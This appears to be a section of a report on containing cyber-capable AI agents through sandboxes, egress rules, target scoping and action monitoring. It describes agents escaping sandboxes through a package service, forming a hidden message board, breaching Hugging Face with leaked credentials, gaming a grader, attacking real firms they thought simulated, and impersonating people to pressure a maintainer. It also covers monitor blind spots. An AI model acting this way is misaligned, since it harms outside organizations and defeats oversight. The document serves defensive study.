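Helton compares the program with the checks banks make on their customers. Banks confirm who their customers are, learn their normal activity and examine high-risk customers more closely. They don't expect to stop every crime, but a criminal has to leave a name and a record. Helton found Anthropic's verification far from robust and wasn't sure whether the company wanted to prevent attacks or protect itself from lawsuits. Anthropic's later requirements for Red Team Access are much more demanding, though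 they still rely partly on an organization's own statements.

OpenAI accepts that its filters can block legitimate defensive work, and has responded mainly by adding access tiers and training models that refuse less. Its August announcement quotes the technology chief of SpecterOps, a security firm with early access, who said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of occasional effort. This is a customer's testimonial, and some of the improvement probably came from a more capable model rather than fewer refusals. According to *Daybreak*, OpenAI is also offering $1 billion in subsidized access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers.

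Anthropic defends the safety margin as a deliberate choice that it can adjust. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced plans to expand the verification program, and the three tiers followed in October. Anthropic warns that approved users may still have allowed work blocked while it tries to reduce false alarms. These replies are reasonable for a security team that can apply before it needs access, but they offer much less to an independent researcher who doesn't qualify for exploit development or a company that discovers an intruder before it has applied.

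A verified user's agent that refuses less can also do more damage by mistake. OpenAI says models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misuse and from misalignment, in which a model pursues something its user did not intend. It advises Daybreak customers to run security work in isolated environments, away from sensitive production systems and the open internet, and to test the isolation regularly.

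## What a sandbox contains and what it lets out

OpenAI recommends that its Daybreak customers use isolated environments, or sandboxes, which limit the files, processes and networks that an agent's commands can reach. A developer who trusts the sandbox can let an agent write and run exploits and expect any damage to stay inside. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's own agents got out of their sandboxes during a test and broke into Hugging Face.

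### Layers of isolation

If a tester asks an agent to turn the damaged picture into a working exploit, the sandbox must confine the effects of the finished exploit, and of everything the agent tries along the way, to a disposable copy of the photo-printing program.

File limits let the agent change the test program and its own scripts but not the rest of the tester's computer. They also have to protect settings files, because other programs read those files and may act on what the agent has written. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, which draws on six months of attacks on agents by the company's own testers, recommends that the operating system let an agent write only in a workspace from which nothing can run.

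Process isolation keeps the agent's commands from interfering with other programs on the machine. A container goes further and gives the agent what looks like its own computer, with separate files, processes and network connections. But all the containers on a machine share its kernel, so a kernel flaw can let the agent escape. Agents are getting better at exploiting these flaws; GPT-5.5 exploited 22 of them in ExploitGym.

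A virtual machine has its own kernel, which removes that route. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that an agent in a lightweight virtual machine would have to break out through the virtualization software, which is much harder but not impossible. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from an ordinary virtual machine but not from a minimal one designed for security.

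None of these layers protects anyone else's computer if the agent can still send traffic to it. Egress rules limit that traffic, either by blocking everything that leaves the sandbox or by allowing only certain destinations. NVIDIA's testers found that strict egress rules slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable, because they had to do everything through the agent instead of connecting to its machine directly.

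### Codex's modes and defaults

OpenAI's agent Codex runs its commands in a sandbox unless the user turns the sandbox off. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three modes.

| Mode | Files | Commands and network |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Can read files, needs approval to edit them | Needs approval to run commands |
| Workspace-write | Can edit files in the project folder | Runs routine commands, with the network off by default |
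| Danger-full-access | No limits | No limits |

Workspace-write is the usual mode for work on a user's own computer. Its limits also apply to any program that Codex starts, including an exploit it has just written. To edit a file outside the workspace or use the network, Codex needs approval from the user or, if the user prefers, from a second agent that reviews such requests.

This review doesn't cover actions inside the sandbox. Opening a picture requires no network access, so the sandbox wouldn't stop an agent from spending hours refining the malicious picture against a local copy of the printing program without asking anyone.

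The cloud version of Codex works in two phases. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a setup phase can use the network to install software, and then the agent starts work offline unless the user has enabled internet access. Any passwords or keys the user supplied for setup are removed before the agent starts, so it can't leak them. Codex can also search a store of web pages that OpenAI maintains, so it can look up documentation without a live connection.

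Users who need a network connection can restrict it to a list of approved domains, but this takes a separate setting. Without that setting, turning on the network in the local version gives commands unrestricted outbound access. Codex checks whether an approved name leads to a public address, but OpenAI calls this check a best effort and advises users who expect hostile interference to also enforce rules on outbound traffic at a lower level.

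Some users run Codex in a container and switch off Codex's built-in sandbox. OpenAI supports this but warns that a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials.

### Containing a test and containing an exploit

A sandbox can keep a test from harming outside systems, but it can't keep someone from copying the finished exploit and using it elsewhere. In workspace-write mode, the agent saves the malicious picture in the tester's project folder. An honest tester wants it there, but a dishonest one can upload it to the printing company's website from an ordinary browser. The egress rules don't block that upload because they apply only to the agent's commands.

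Even if the user couldn't open the folder, the agent could repeat the exploit in its answers, because an exploit is mostly text. NVIDIA's testers found a similar gap with passwords and keys. Egress rules stopped them from sending these secrets out over the network, but they gradually talked agents into revealing several in the chat.

A provider could try to keep the exploit code contained by running the whole loop on its own servers and returning only a verdict and a patch. That might be enough for a maintainer deciding which of several hundred flaws to fix first. But a reporter who has to send GitHub a working proof of concept would need the code, as would a developer who wants to test a repair against variations of an attack. The verdict and patch would also help an attacker, since Mythos Preview was able to build exploits from patches alone.

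A sandbox can therefore only partly replace content refusal. It guards against accidents, such as an exploit that damages the wrong machine, and against agents that exceed their instructions. It does very little to stop a user who wants a weapon, and it may even give that user a safe place to practice. A provider that stops refusing exploit requests because its agent runs in a sandbox still has to decide which users to trust with the results.

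### The July 2026 incident

A sandbox should be able to protect outside systems during a test, but OpenAI's failed to do so. The company was running ExploitGym on its models without the filters and other safeguards that apply to customers. Most of the later activity came from an internal research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol playing a smaller part. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not plan to release it.

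Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct access to the internet. Because agents often need software packages, OpenAI allowed them one route out, through an internal service called Artifactory that downloaded packages for them.

Agents had been misusing Artifactory since the spring. On May 12 an agent in a training run left a note there asking other agents for a file missing from its environment. Others found the note and added their own, and the service became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. By May 26 agents had also used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using the board.

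On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call responders still advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents kept using Artifactory so heavily that it crashed on July 4. Investigators then found the administrator-level break-in, took the service offline and rebuilt it with the known flaw blocked. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the people leading the response didn't know about the message board or didn't understand its significance.

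By July 8, agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board. They then exploited another previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to get past the network controls. Several guessed that Hugging Face might host answers to their test. On July 10, one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users exposed online and posted them on the board.

Between July 11 and 13, agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's software to enter its production systems. They ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of other private data. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of linked machines in under 13 hours. In its forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, The Decoder reported.

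Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, another security alert led OpenAI to its agents, which were gaining administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters that day. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI connected the agents to the intrusion on July 20. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, ten days after the intrusion began.

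The intrusion didn't raise the agents' scores. Most had already obtained the secret by cheating, but some had read the published paper on the test and learned that an exploit also had to use the assigned flaw. Those agents kept searching for answers that would pass this check, although OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the agents' behavior over six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to Greenblatt, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used the message board. The agents found a general way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13 (Fortune, 2026), so they give no independent account of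 why staff let the run continue in June.

### The container as one more target

OpenAI had asked the agents to exploit software flaws and had given them a lot of time. Nobody told them to attack Artifactory or Hugging Face, but the systems around them were also software with flaws. An agent that treats its own container as another target is doing, on a larger scale, what Wang and colleagues' agents did when they switched to an unassigned flaw.

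OpenAI's figures fit this explanation. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved. The longer OpenAI let an agent work, the more likely the agent was to probe its sandbox and end up on the board. The effects of task difficulty and working time are hard to separate, because an agent with an impossible task never reaches a solution that would let it stop.

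Training probably contributed as well. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not see. It found a flaw in the test setup, copied the hidden original and received a reward for the result. OpenAI's review found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

A few agents looked at the message board, called the activity unethical and left. One noted that its task did not cover attacking Hugging Face and paused, but resumed after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

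In later experiments, OpenAI found that running agents with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions could reduce the rate at which they compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring about ordinary customers' agents, but less so about tests with many agents. If a hundredfold reduction had applied to the 1,200 agents on the board, about a dozen would still have taken part, and it took only one agent to find and share the exposed credentials.

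### Rebuilding the sandbox

OpenAI began shutting down ExploitGym on July 19, then removed Artifactory from the environment where its research agents run, and stopped training the research model on July 25. Its August plan covers containment, monitoring, training and incident response. The containment rules require high-risk agents to run in virtual machines without internet access, either directly or through another service. Two independent sets of network controls block that access, so a single flaw should no longer be enough to give an agent access. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can still reach.

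These changes didn't prevent another lapse. On September 20 an agent in training was supposed to identify the author of a blog post from clues, but its search tool returned nothing useful. It found that a misconfigured address-lookup service would pass messages to the outside, and used it to question a public chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that monitoring caught this in less than 15 minutes and a person soon began to review it. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff canceled it by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI paused frontier training until October 1.

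Agents in training now work in what OpenAI calls an "offline world" of stored web pages. They still have browsers and coding tools but no access to live websites, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI tested the new arrangement by having teams of its strongest models attack it. The models escaped from virtual machines and found a hidden way for isolated agents to communicate.

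OpenAI had kept a few outside connections open for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the attacking agents found flaws in almost all of these services, and that the flaws gave them limited internet access. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said the agents found no route they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. The company has since patched software and tightened network limits, but outside evaluators haven't verified all the fixes, according to Diario TI.

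By November these measures had become standing rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) commits the company to training frontier models without live internet access and to having its strongest models continually test the containment. It also concludes from the July incident that OpenAI should not rely on sandboxing alone.

A central system at OpenAI can now halt a research run within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the software running the model has to check with this system before it generates output, so stopping a run doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, output also stops if this system fails.

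This would have helped in September, when the automatic stop failed, but not in June, when staff could have ended the run and saw no need to. A rule in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) addresses the June problem more directly. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If everything works, a dangerous run should stop about an hour after the monitors detect it. That would have been fast enough to limit the Hugging Face intrusion, though faster agents could do more in an hour.

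The Australian government published guidance in November for organizations that test AI on hacking tasks, particularly with safeguards reduced or switched off. *Securing AI testing environments* advises them to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. It also advises them to keep permissions to a minimum, use short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke, and rehearse emergency shutdowns. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

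Much of this advice applies directly to what went wrong at OpenAI, where many agents shared Artifactory credentials and responders chose not to stop a suspicious run. But the guidance covers test environments, not agents in everyday use.

### What isolation costs

The safest sandbox would have no connections, but an agent in it could use only what someone had put there beforehand, and exploit development often requires more. For example, the one agent that found the Xiaomi device's real software needed a network to search the manufacturer's servers. Without one, it would probably have attacked an imitation, as the others did.

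Codex's two-phase design works well when the user knows in advance what the agent will need. But halfway through a long test-and-refine loop, an agent may discover that it needs a different library or an older version of the target. It then has to do without or wait for someone to approve the download, which means the loop no longer runs unattended.

Withholding resources can also give agents a reason to attack the sandbox. The message board began with a missing file, and the September lapse began with a search tool that found nothing useful. In at least one case in May, OpenAI had unintentionally made a task impossible by blocking the internet. Anyone who tightens a sandbox therefore has to check that its tasks can still be completed. OpenAI now also trains its models to report a broken task or stop safely instead of trying to work around the problem.

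Disconnecting data centers from the internet entirely would be a larger undertaking. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler said it would require research teams at data centers around the world, and questioned whether the added security would justify the expense, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. OpenAI keeps some connections partly because its staff need them to monitor the agents for safety, but agents could also get out through them.

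Even without full disconnection, containment has caused considerable delay and expense. In August OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning (training through rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. A small security firm can set up a hardened virtual machine for much less, but it probably can't afford to have teams of frontier models attack the machine for weeks.

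Some legitimate work can't happen in isolation. If the photo-printing company hires a tester to attack its live servers, the tester's agent needs a connection to them. The egress rules have to let real attacks reach that company's machines and block them everywhere else.

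## Limiting which systems an agent may attack

A target restriction lets a tester's agent attack the photo-printing company's servers and nobody else's. This is closer to how the law treats hacking than a rule about exploit code would be. Uploading the malicious picture to the company's website is ordinary paid work if the company has hired the tester, but uploading it to a competitor's website is a crime, even if both companies run the same program and the picture does no lasting damage.

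### Permission in the law

The main US law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorization or going beyond the authorization one has. In *Van Buren v. United States*, a police officer had searched a license-plate database for money. The Supreme Court held that the ban on unauthorized access does not cover people who misuse data they are allowed to see, whatever their motive, according to The Federal Docket's *DOJ releases updated charging policy* (2022).

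In May 2022, the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Until then, good motives gave researchers no formal protection from federal charges. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw. They must also work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make that kind of device or service safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify, even if they call it research.

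The policy matters most to researchers who lack permission, since testers who stay within the owner's permission are already authorized. It protects those without permission only from federal prosecutors. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that a company can still sue, and EFF's *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022) adds that some state anti-hacking laws are broader than the federal one. An AI provider would also have trouble applying the policy's test to its users, because the test depends on what researchers intend and what they later do with their findings.

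Someone may have permission to use only part of a computer. The department's example is a person who is allowed to use one email account and knowingly opens other people's. Coding agents make "knowingly" harder to apply, because a tester who leaves an agent running overnight may not learn until morning which accounts it opened.

In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act of 1990 makes unauthorized access an offense, and in May 2026 the government announced plans to amend it. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports that the planned defense for researchers would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, so they couldn't build the proof of concept that a company like GitHub now expects. They would also need an accreditation that about 300 people hold, and would have to carry out the tests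 personally. The proposals did not address whether a test run by an AI agent would meet that requirement. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposals.

Portugal has gone much further. A 2025 law accepts that some good-faith research happens without explicit permission, according to Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026). Researchers must report flaws immediately, avoid harmful actions such as installing malware and, within ten days of the repair, delete any data they obtained.

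Companies can also give strangers permission in advance. Many that pay for vulnerability reports publish a safe harbor, a promise to treat research within their rules as authorized and not to sue over it. The rules usually list the systems that researchers may test and forbid certain methods. A safe harbor covers only what the company has the right to offer, so the printing company can invite the public to attack its upload page but not its suppliers' systems.

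### Turning permission into a limit

Contract terms are the simplest way to limit an agent to systems its user has permission to attack. OpenAI's terms, for example, make verified users responsible for staying within the approved scope, and its abuse policy also covers people who start with permission and then exceed it. Such terms deter people with a business or a reputation to lose, but they don't stop an agent from connecting to the wrong machine. A provider may also find it hard to tell whether an authorization letter is forged.

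Professional testers normally agree with their client on a written scope that lists the systems they may attack and the methods they may use. An agent can receive the same list in its instructions. The client decides what goes on the list, but the model has to interpret it, and a phrase like "the printing company's systems" doesn't make clear whether a rented server counts.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to include a scope in every prompt, covering targets, permitted actions and network boundaries. Anthropic wants the boundaries phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If someone misconfigures the network, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and may mislead the model about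 everything it finds outside the boundary.

A provider can require proof of control instead of taking the user's word. For a website, the provider issues a random code, the user publishes it in the domain's settings or on the site itself, and a program checks that it is there. Companies that issue security certificates for websites use this method. For a repository, where a project keeps its code, the provider can check whether the user's account has administrator rights.

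However, an intruder who has taken over a website can also publish the code, so the code proves control of the site but not ownership. The owner of a domain can point its name at someone else's machine, so a code in the domain's settings proves control of only the name. Anyone can copy an open-source project and prove control of the copy. Testing that copy harms nobody, but the resulting exploit may work against everyone who runs the original.

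With a network allowlist, software outside the sandbox blocks every connection except those to approved addresses, whatever the model has concluded about the target. Someone still has to enter the right addresses and apply the rule to every route out. An allowlist can also allow too much, because one address at a cloud company can serve many customers, and an approved machine may forward traffic to others. At OpenAI, agents reached the internet through the one internal service they had permission to use.

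Anything these measures miss is left to the model's own judgment. Only the model can respond to a situation nobody foresaw, such as an approved server that turns out to hold a hospital's records. But the model is then checking itself, using only what it can observe from its working environment.

### One staging host and someone else's storage

Suppose the printing company hires a tester and permits attacks on a single staging host, which runs a private copy of its website where developers try out changes. The tester's agent uploads the malicious picture, and the exploit lets it run commands on that host. In a settings file, the agent finds credentials for another company's online storage service, where the printing company keeps customers' pictures.

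The client gave permission to attack only one host, so an agent imitating an intruder isn't authorized to use the credentials on other systems, even if they work and a real intruder would probably use them. The client could perhaps extend its permission to its own storage account, but not to the rest of the storage company's systems.

The tester's contract with the AI provider forbids this step but doesn't prevent it. Proof of control won't prevent it either if the provider checked only the staging host, once, at the start. A stricter provider could demand proof for each new target, and the printing company could probably supply it by placing a file in its storage account. This would show that the printing company controls the account, but not that the storage company has agreed to an attack on its service.

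An allowlist containing only the staging host blocks a direct connection from the agent's sandbox to the storage service. However, the agent now also controls the staging host, which has its own connection to the service because the website has to load pictures. On the tester's network, a request sent this way would look like permitted traffic to the staging host. To close this route, the printing company would have to restrict the host's outgoing traffic. It could also give the host a separate storage account with no real pictures, so stolen credentials would expose very little.

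The written scope could address this case explicitly, for example by telling the agent to test only this host and to report any credentials without using them. A vaguer instruction, such as to find out how far an attacker could get, would give the agent a reason to continue beyond that host. Even if the agent stops, its report will contain the credentials, and the agent's restrictions don't prevent the tester from using them by hand.

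### Claude models on real systems

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched its own records for tests in which a model might have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations.

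Each test asked the model to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the environments, which Irregular built, did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Neither company had noticed. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could look for the secret. The models didn't have to break out of anything to reach the internet, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point.

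The review relied on an AI agent to search the records, and it missed a batch of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across those runs in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records from a much wider range of tests and training, and found nothing else as serious.

| Model | What it did | How it explained the real systems |
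|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Gained administrator access to an outside system and read one person's information | Part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target and took data from it | A real company that was included in the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database with leaked credentials | A simulated internet |
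| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | A sealed copy of the internet containing other contestants' targets |

In the three incidents disclosed in July, the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Two of the organizations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

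Two of the four incidents began when the assigned target became unreachable. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally knocked its target off the network, concluded that the task was impossible and tried to quit, but the command for quitting did not work. It tried to quit seven more times during the run. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with permission to abandon a broken task, the model did so every time within four turns of finding its target gone. Giving an agent a working way to quit may therefore be one of the easier ways to keep it from attacking other systems.

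### Mistaking the real for the simulated

Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then concluded that the internet it had reached was simulated, partly because it did not recognize the authorities behind the websites' security certificates and the year on the computers was 2026. Both the certificates and the date were genuine. When security companies' automated scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

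In Anthropic's longer investigation, published in September, researchers tested whether the model could have recognized that the systems were real. They showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its commands one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labeled incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

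Recognizing the evidence might not have been enough to stop the model. The researchers replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, with added signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged this possibility in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead with publishing about as often as before. In another set of replays, a flat statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing by the original route, but in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to publish instead.

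Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that it had reached a real company, but assumed that a company with the right name, reachable from the test network, must be part of the test. In replays, further proof that the company was real made almost no difference, while information about permission had a large effect. The model took some action toward the company's system in about 69% of unmodified replays. The rate fell to 23% when the system displayed a notice forbidding access, and nearly all of that activity was only reading. It fell to zero when the operator told the model that access was prohibited. A clear scope would probably have prevented the attack, at least for this model.

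The research model used roughly 50,000 tokens to investigate whether its internet was real and reached the wrong conclusion. Much later, it recognized a real company's name and stopped on its own. In July, Anthropic presented the stop as a cautiously hopeful sign about its newest models. By September, Anthropic had replayed the run from that point and found that the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop may have been luck.

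Anthropic also changed its view of the incidents as a whole. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September it attributed them partly to recklessness and to reasoning biased toward whatever let the model continue. It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. The later account is more convincing because it rests on experiments as well as the models' own explanations, and because it reflects worse on the company. Anthropic has also engaged METR to investigate independently.

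### Instructions fade

The September investigation also tested how long a written reminder of scope stays effective. Researchers replayed points near Mythos 5's harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since reading it, and never when there was no reminder.

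Mythos 5's full run lasted 1,881 actions, so a scope stated only in the opening prompt could be far back in the model's context by the time it mattered. A correctly configured allowlist would block the same address at the last action as at the first. A harness could repeat the scope before every action, which would probably help, but the model would still have to decide whether the scope covered a particular machine. Written instructions are more useful for distinctions that a network filter can't make, such as whether an agent may read a customer's record or only confirm that it could.

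Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to use limits of both kinds. By default, the sandbox should have no connection except to the model, and evaluators should verify this before every evaluation. Before the real test, they should also confirm that the task is solvable and have the model try to break out of the sandbox under close supervision. They should give the written scope to a monitor that can end the run.

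### Newer models in a simulated test

Anthropic built a simulated version of the tests to compare its models. The models could solve it only by going outside the stated scope. The researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took such an action in 82%, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%.

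These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 also did harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. This is only partly reassuring, because Mythos 5 had said the same about the real internet.

The results don't show steady improvement from one generation to the next. Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company, took severely harmful actions in 22% of the simulated runs, a lower rate than either newer model. Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier. When training it, Anthropic had dropped some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behavior.

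### The UK institute's open connection

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident with Mythos 5 in the same month, but it had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge on seven models, with the developers' filters off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

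In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created false identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. The maintainer refused. AISI noticed only when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving the system, and shut down the tests within about an hour. It has found no evidence of resulting harm, but says that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

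The agents had no instructions to stay off other people's systems or to avoid deceiving anyone. AISI had not previously thought such instructions clearly necessary for models with safety training. In some runs, a badly configured prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within its scope. But agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had the correct instructions, so the prompt error can't be the whole explanation.

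AISI is now adding finer network controls to these tests and will require a justification for internet access. An allowlist limited to download sites would have been safer but might not have prevented the worst case, because GitHub, where the agent submitted the malicious code, is also one of the most common places to download tools. The controls would have to let agents download files from GitHub without letting them post anything there, which means checking what an agent does at an address as well as which address it contacts.

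### Where an exploit was tested

If all these limits work, the tester's agent attacks only the staging host, and the network's records prove it. This benefits the printing company, the storage company and everyone else whose machines the agent might have reached. The records could also help the tester show that the agent stayed within the client's permission.

A target restriction can show where someone tested an exploit, but as with a sandbox, it doesn't limit where they use the finished exploit. An attacker could also develop the exploit within the technical limits by installing the printing program on their own server and naming that server as the only target. They really would control the server, so they would pass a proof of control, and the agent would never need to connect to anyone else's system.

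## Monitoring what an agent does

Sandboxing and target restrictions don't stop an attacker who practices on their own server, because the agent stays inside the sandbox and contacts only permitted targets. Action-level monitoring might still reveal what the agent is building. It checks what the agent does, call by call or across a session, as well as what it writes. The monitor is usually another language model, because no person could read every command.

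### One action, a session, an account

Suppose the tester's agent is about to upload the malicious picture to the printing company's staging host. Its harness can hold the command and send it to a monitor, along with some recent context and the permissions the tester has given. The monitor then allows the command, blocks it or refers it to a person.

A monitor that checks one action at a time can stop harm before it happens. It works well for actions that are dangerous in themselves, such as deleting a customer database, but poorly for exploit development, because the command that opens a malformed image looks the same on the first attempt as on the two-hundredth.

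A monitor that reads the whole session can also use the order of events, which helps when each step alone could pass for routine work. For example, if the agent finds the storage company's credentials in a settings file and the staging host then starts sending unusual requests to the storage service, the agent is probably using credentials it should only have reported.

Some patterns appear only in an account's activity over weeks. In the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed, attackers used Claude Code against 30 organizations, and the agent did 80–90% of the work without direct human control, according to CircleID. The attackers told the model to act as a cybersecurity employee. That story is believable in one session, but less so across 30 targets whose owners have not agreed to testing. But a testing firm with 30 clients could produce a similar record, so the provider also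 needs to know who gave permission.

Even an account's history can be too narrow to monitor on its own. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that Greenblatt and colleagues studied worked in separate sandboxes, and someone reading a single session would have learned little about how many other agents were using the same message board.

### How Codex reviews a request

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how Codex can send its requests for approval to a second agent instead of the user. If the network is off, the tester's agent needs approval to upload the picture. Codex sends this reviewer the exact request and a short transcript, which typically includes the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and relevant commands and results. The reviewer doesn't receive the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing context without changing anything, but rarely does.

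According to OpenAI (2026), the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, as well as high-risk ones that the user has authorized clearly enough. By default, it should refuse to send secrets to untrusted destinations, search for credentials, weaken security broadly or cause serious, irreversible damage. If the tester's instructions name the staging host and describe the client's permission, the reviewer may well approve the upload, but it would be relying on the tester's word for that permission.

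When the reviewer denies a request, Codex gives the main agent the reviewer's reasons and tells it to find a materially safer approach or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can approve one retry of a denied request, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 agent actions from the system's use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran in the sandbox without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

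People find ways to avoid that many interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had given standing approval to any command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. Others turned off the sandbox. An automated reviewer that makes some mistakes can therefore be safer than a person who approves commands without reading them.

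On artificial test cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped its user's wishes. It denied 99.3% of actions in which instructions planted in something the agent had read led it to run an attacker's code or leak data. But OpenAI's own testers found cases where the reviewer wrongly approved commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee.

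### Work that never reaches the reviewer

For exploit development, the 9,280 unreviewed actions matter most. OpenAI says auto-review "only evaluates actions that ask to cross a boundary." GPT-5.4's successful exploits in ExploitGym took about 220 model calls on average. If the agent did that work on a local copy with everything already installed, auto-review might evaluate none of it.

The upload of the finished exploit could be the first action the reviewer checks. Even the upload would run without review if the tester had already added the staging host to the list of approved destinations. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may do things inside the sandbox that the reviewer never sees, and they recommend other kinds of monitoring for those actions.

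This is a sensible way to protect users from their agents. While the sandbox holds, a failed exploit can't do much damage outside the test copy, and reviewing every attempt would take time and money. But a user who wants a weapon is happy with what the agent is doing, and their explicit request counts in favor of approval.

### Claude Code's auto mode

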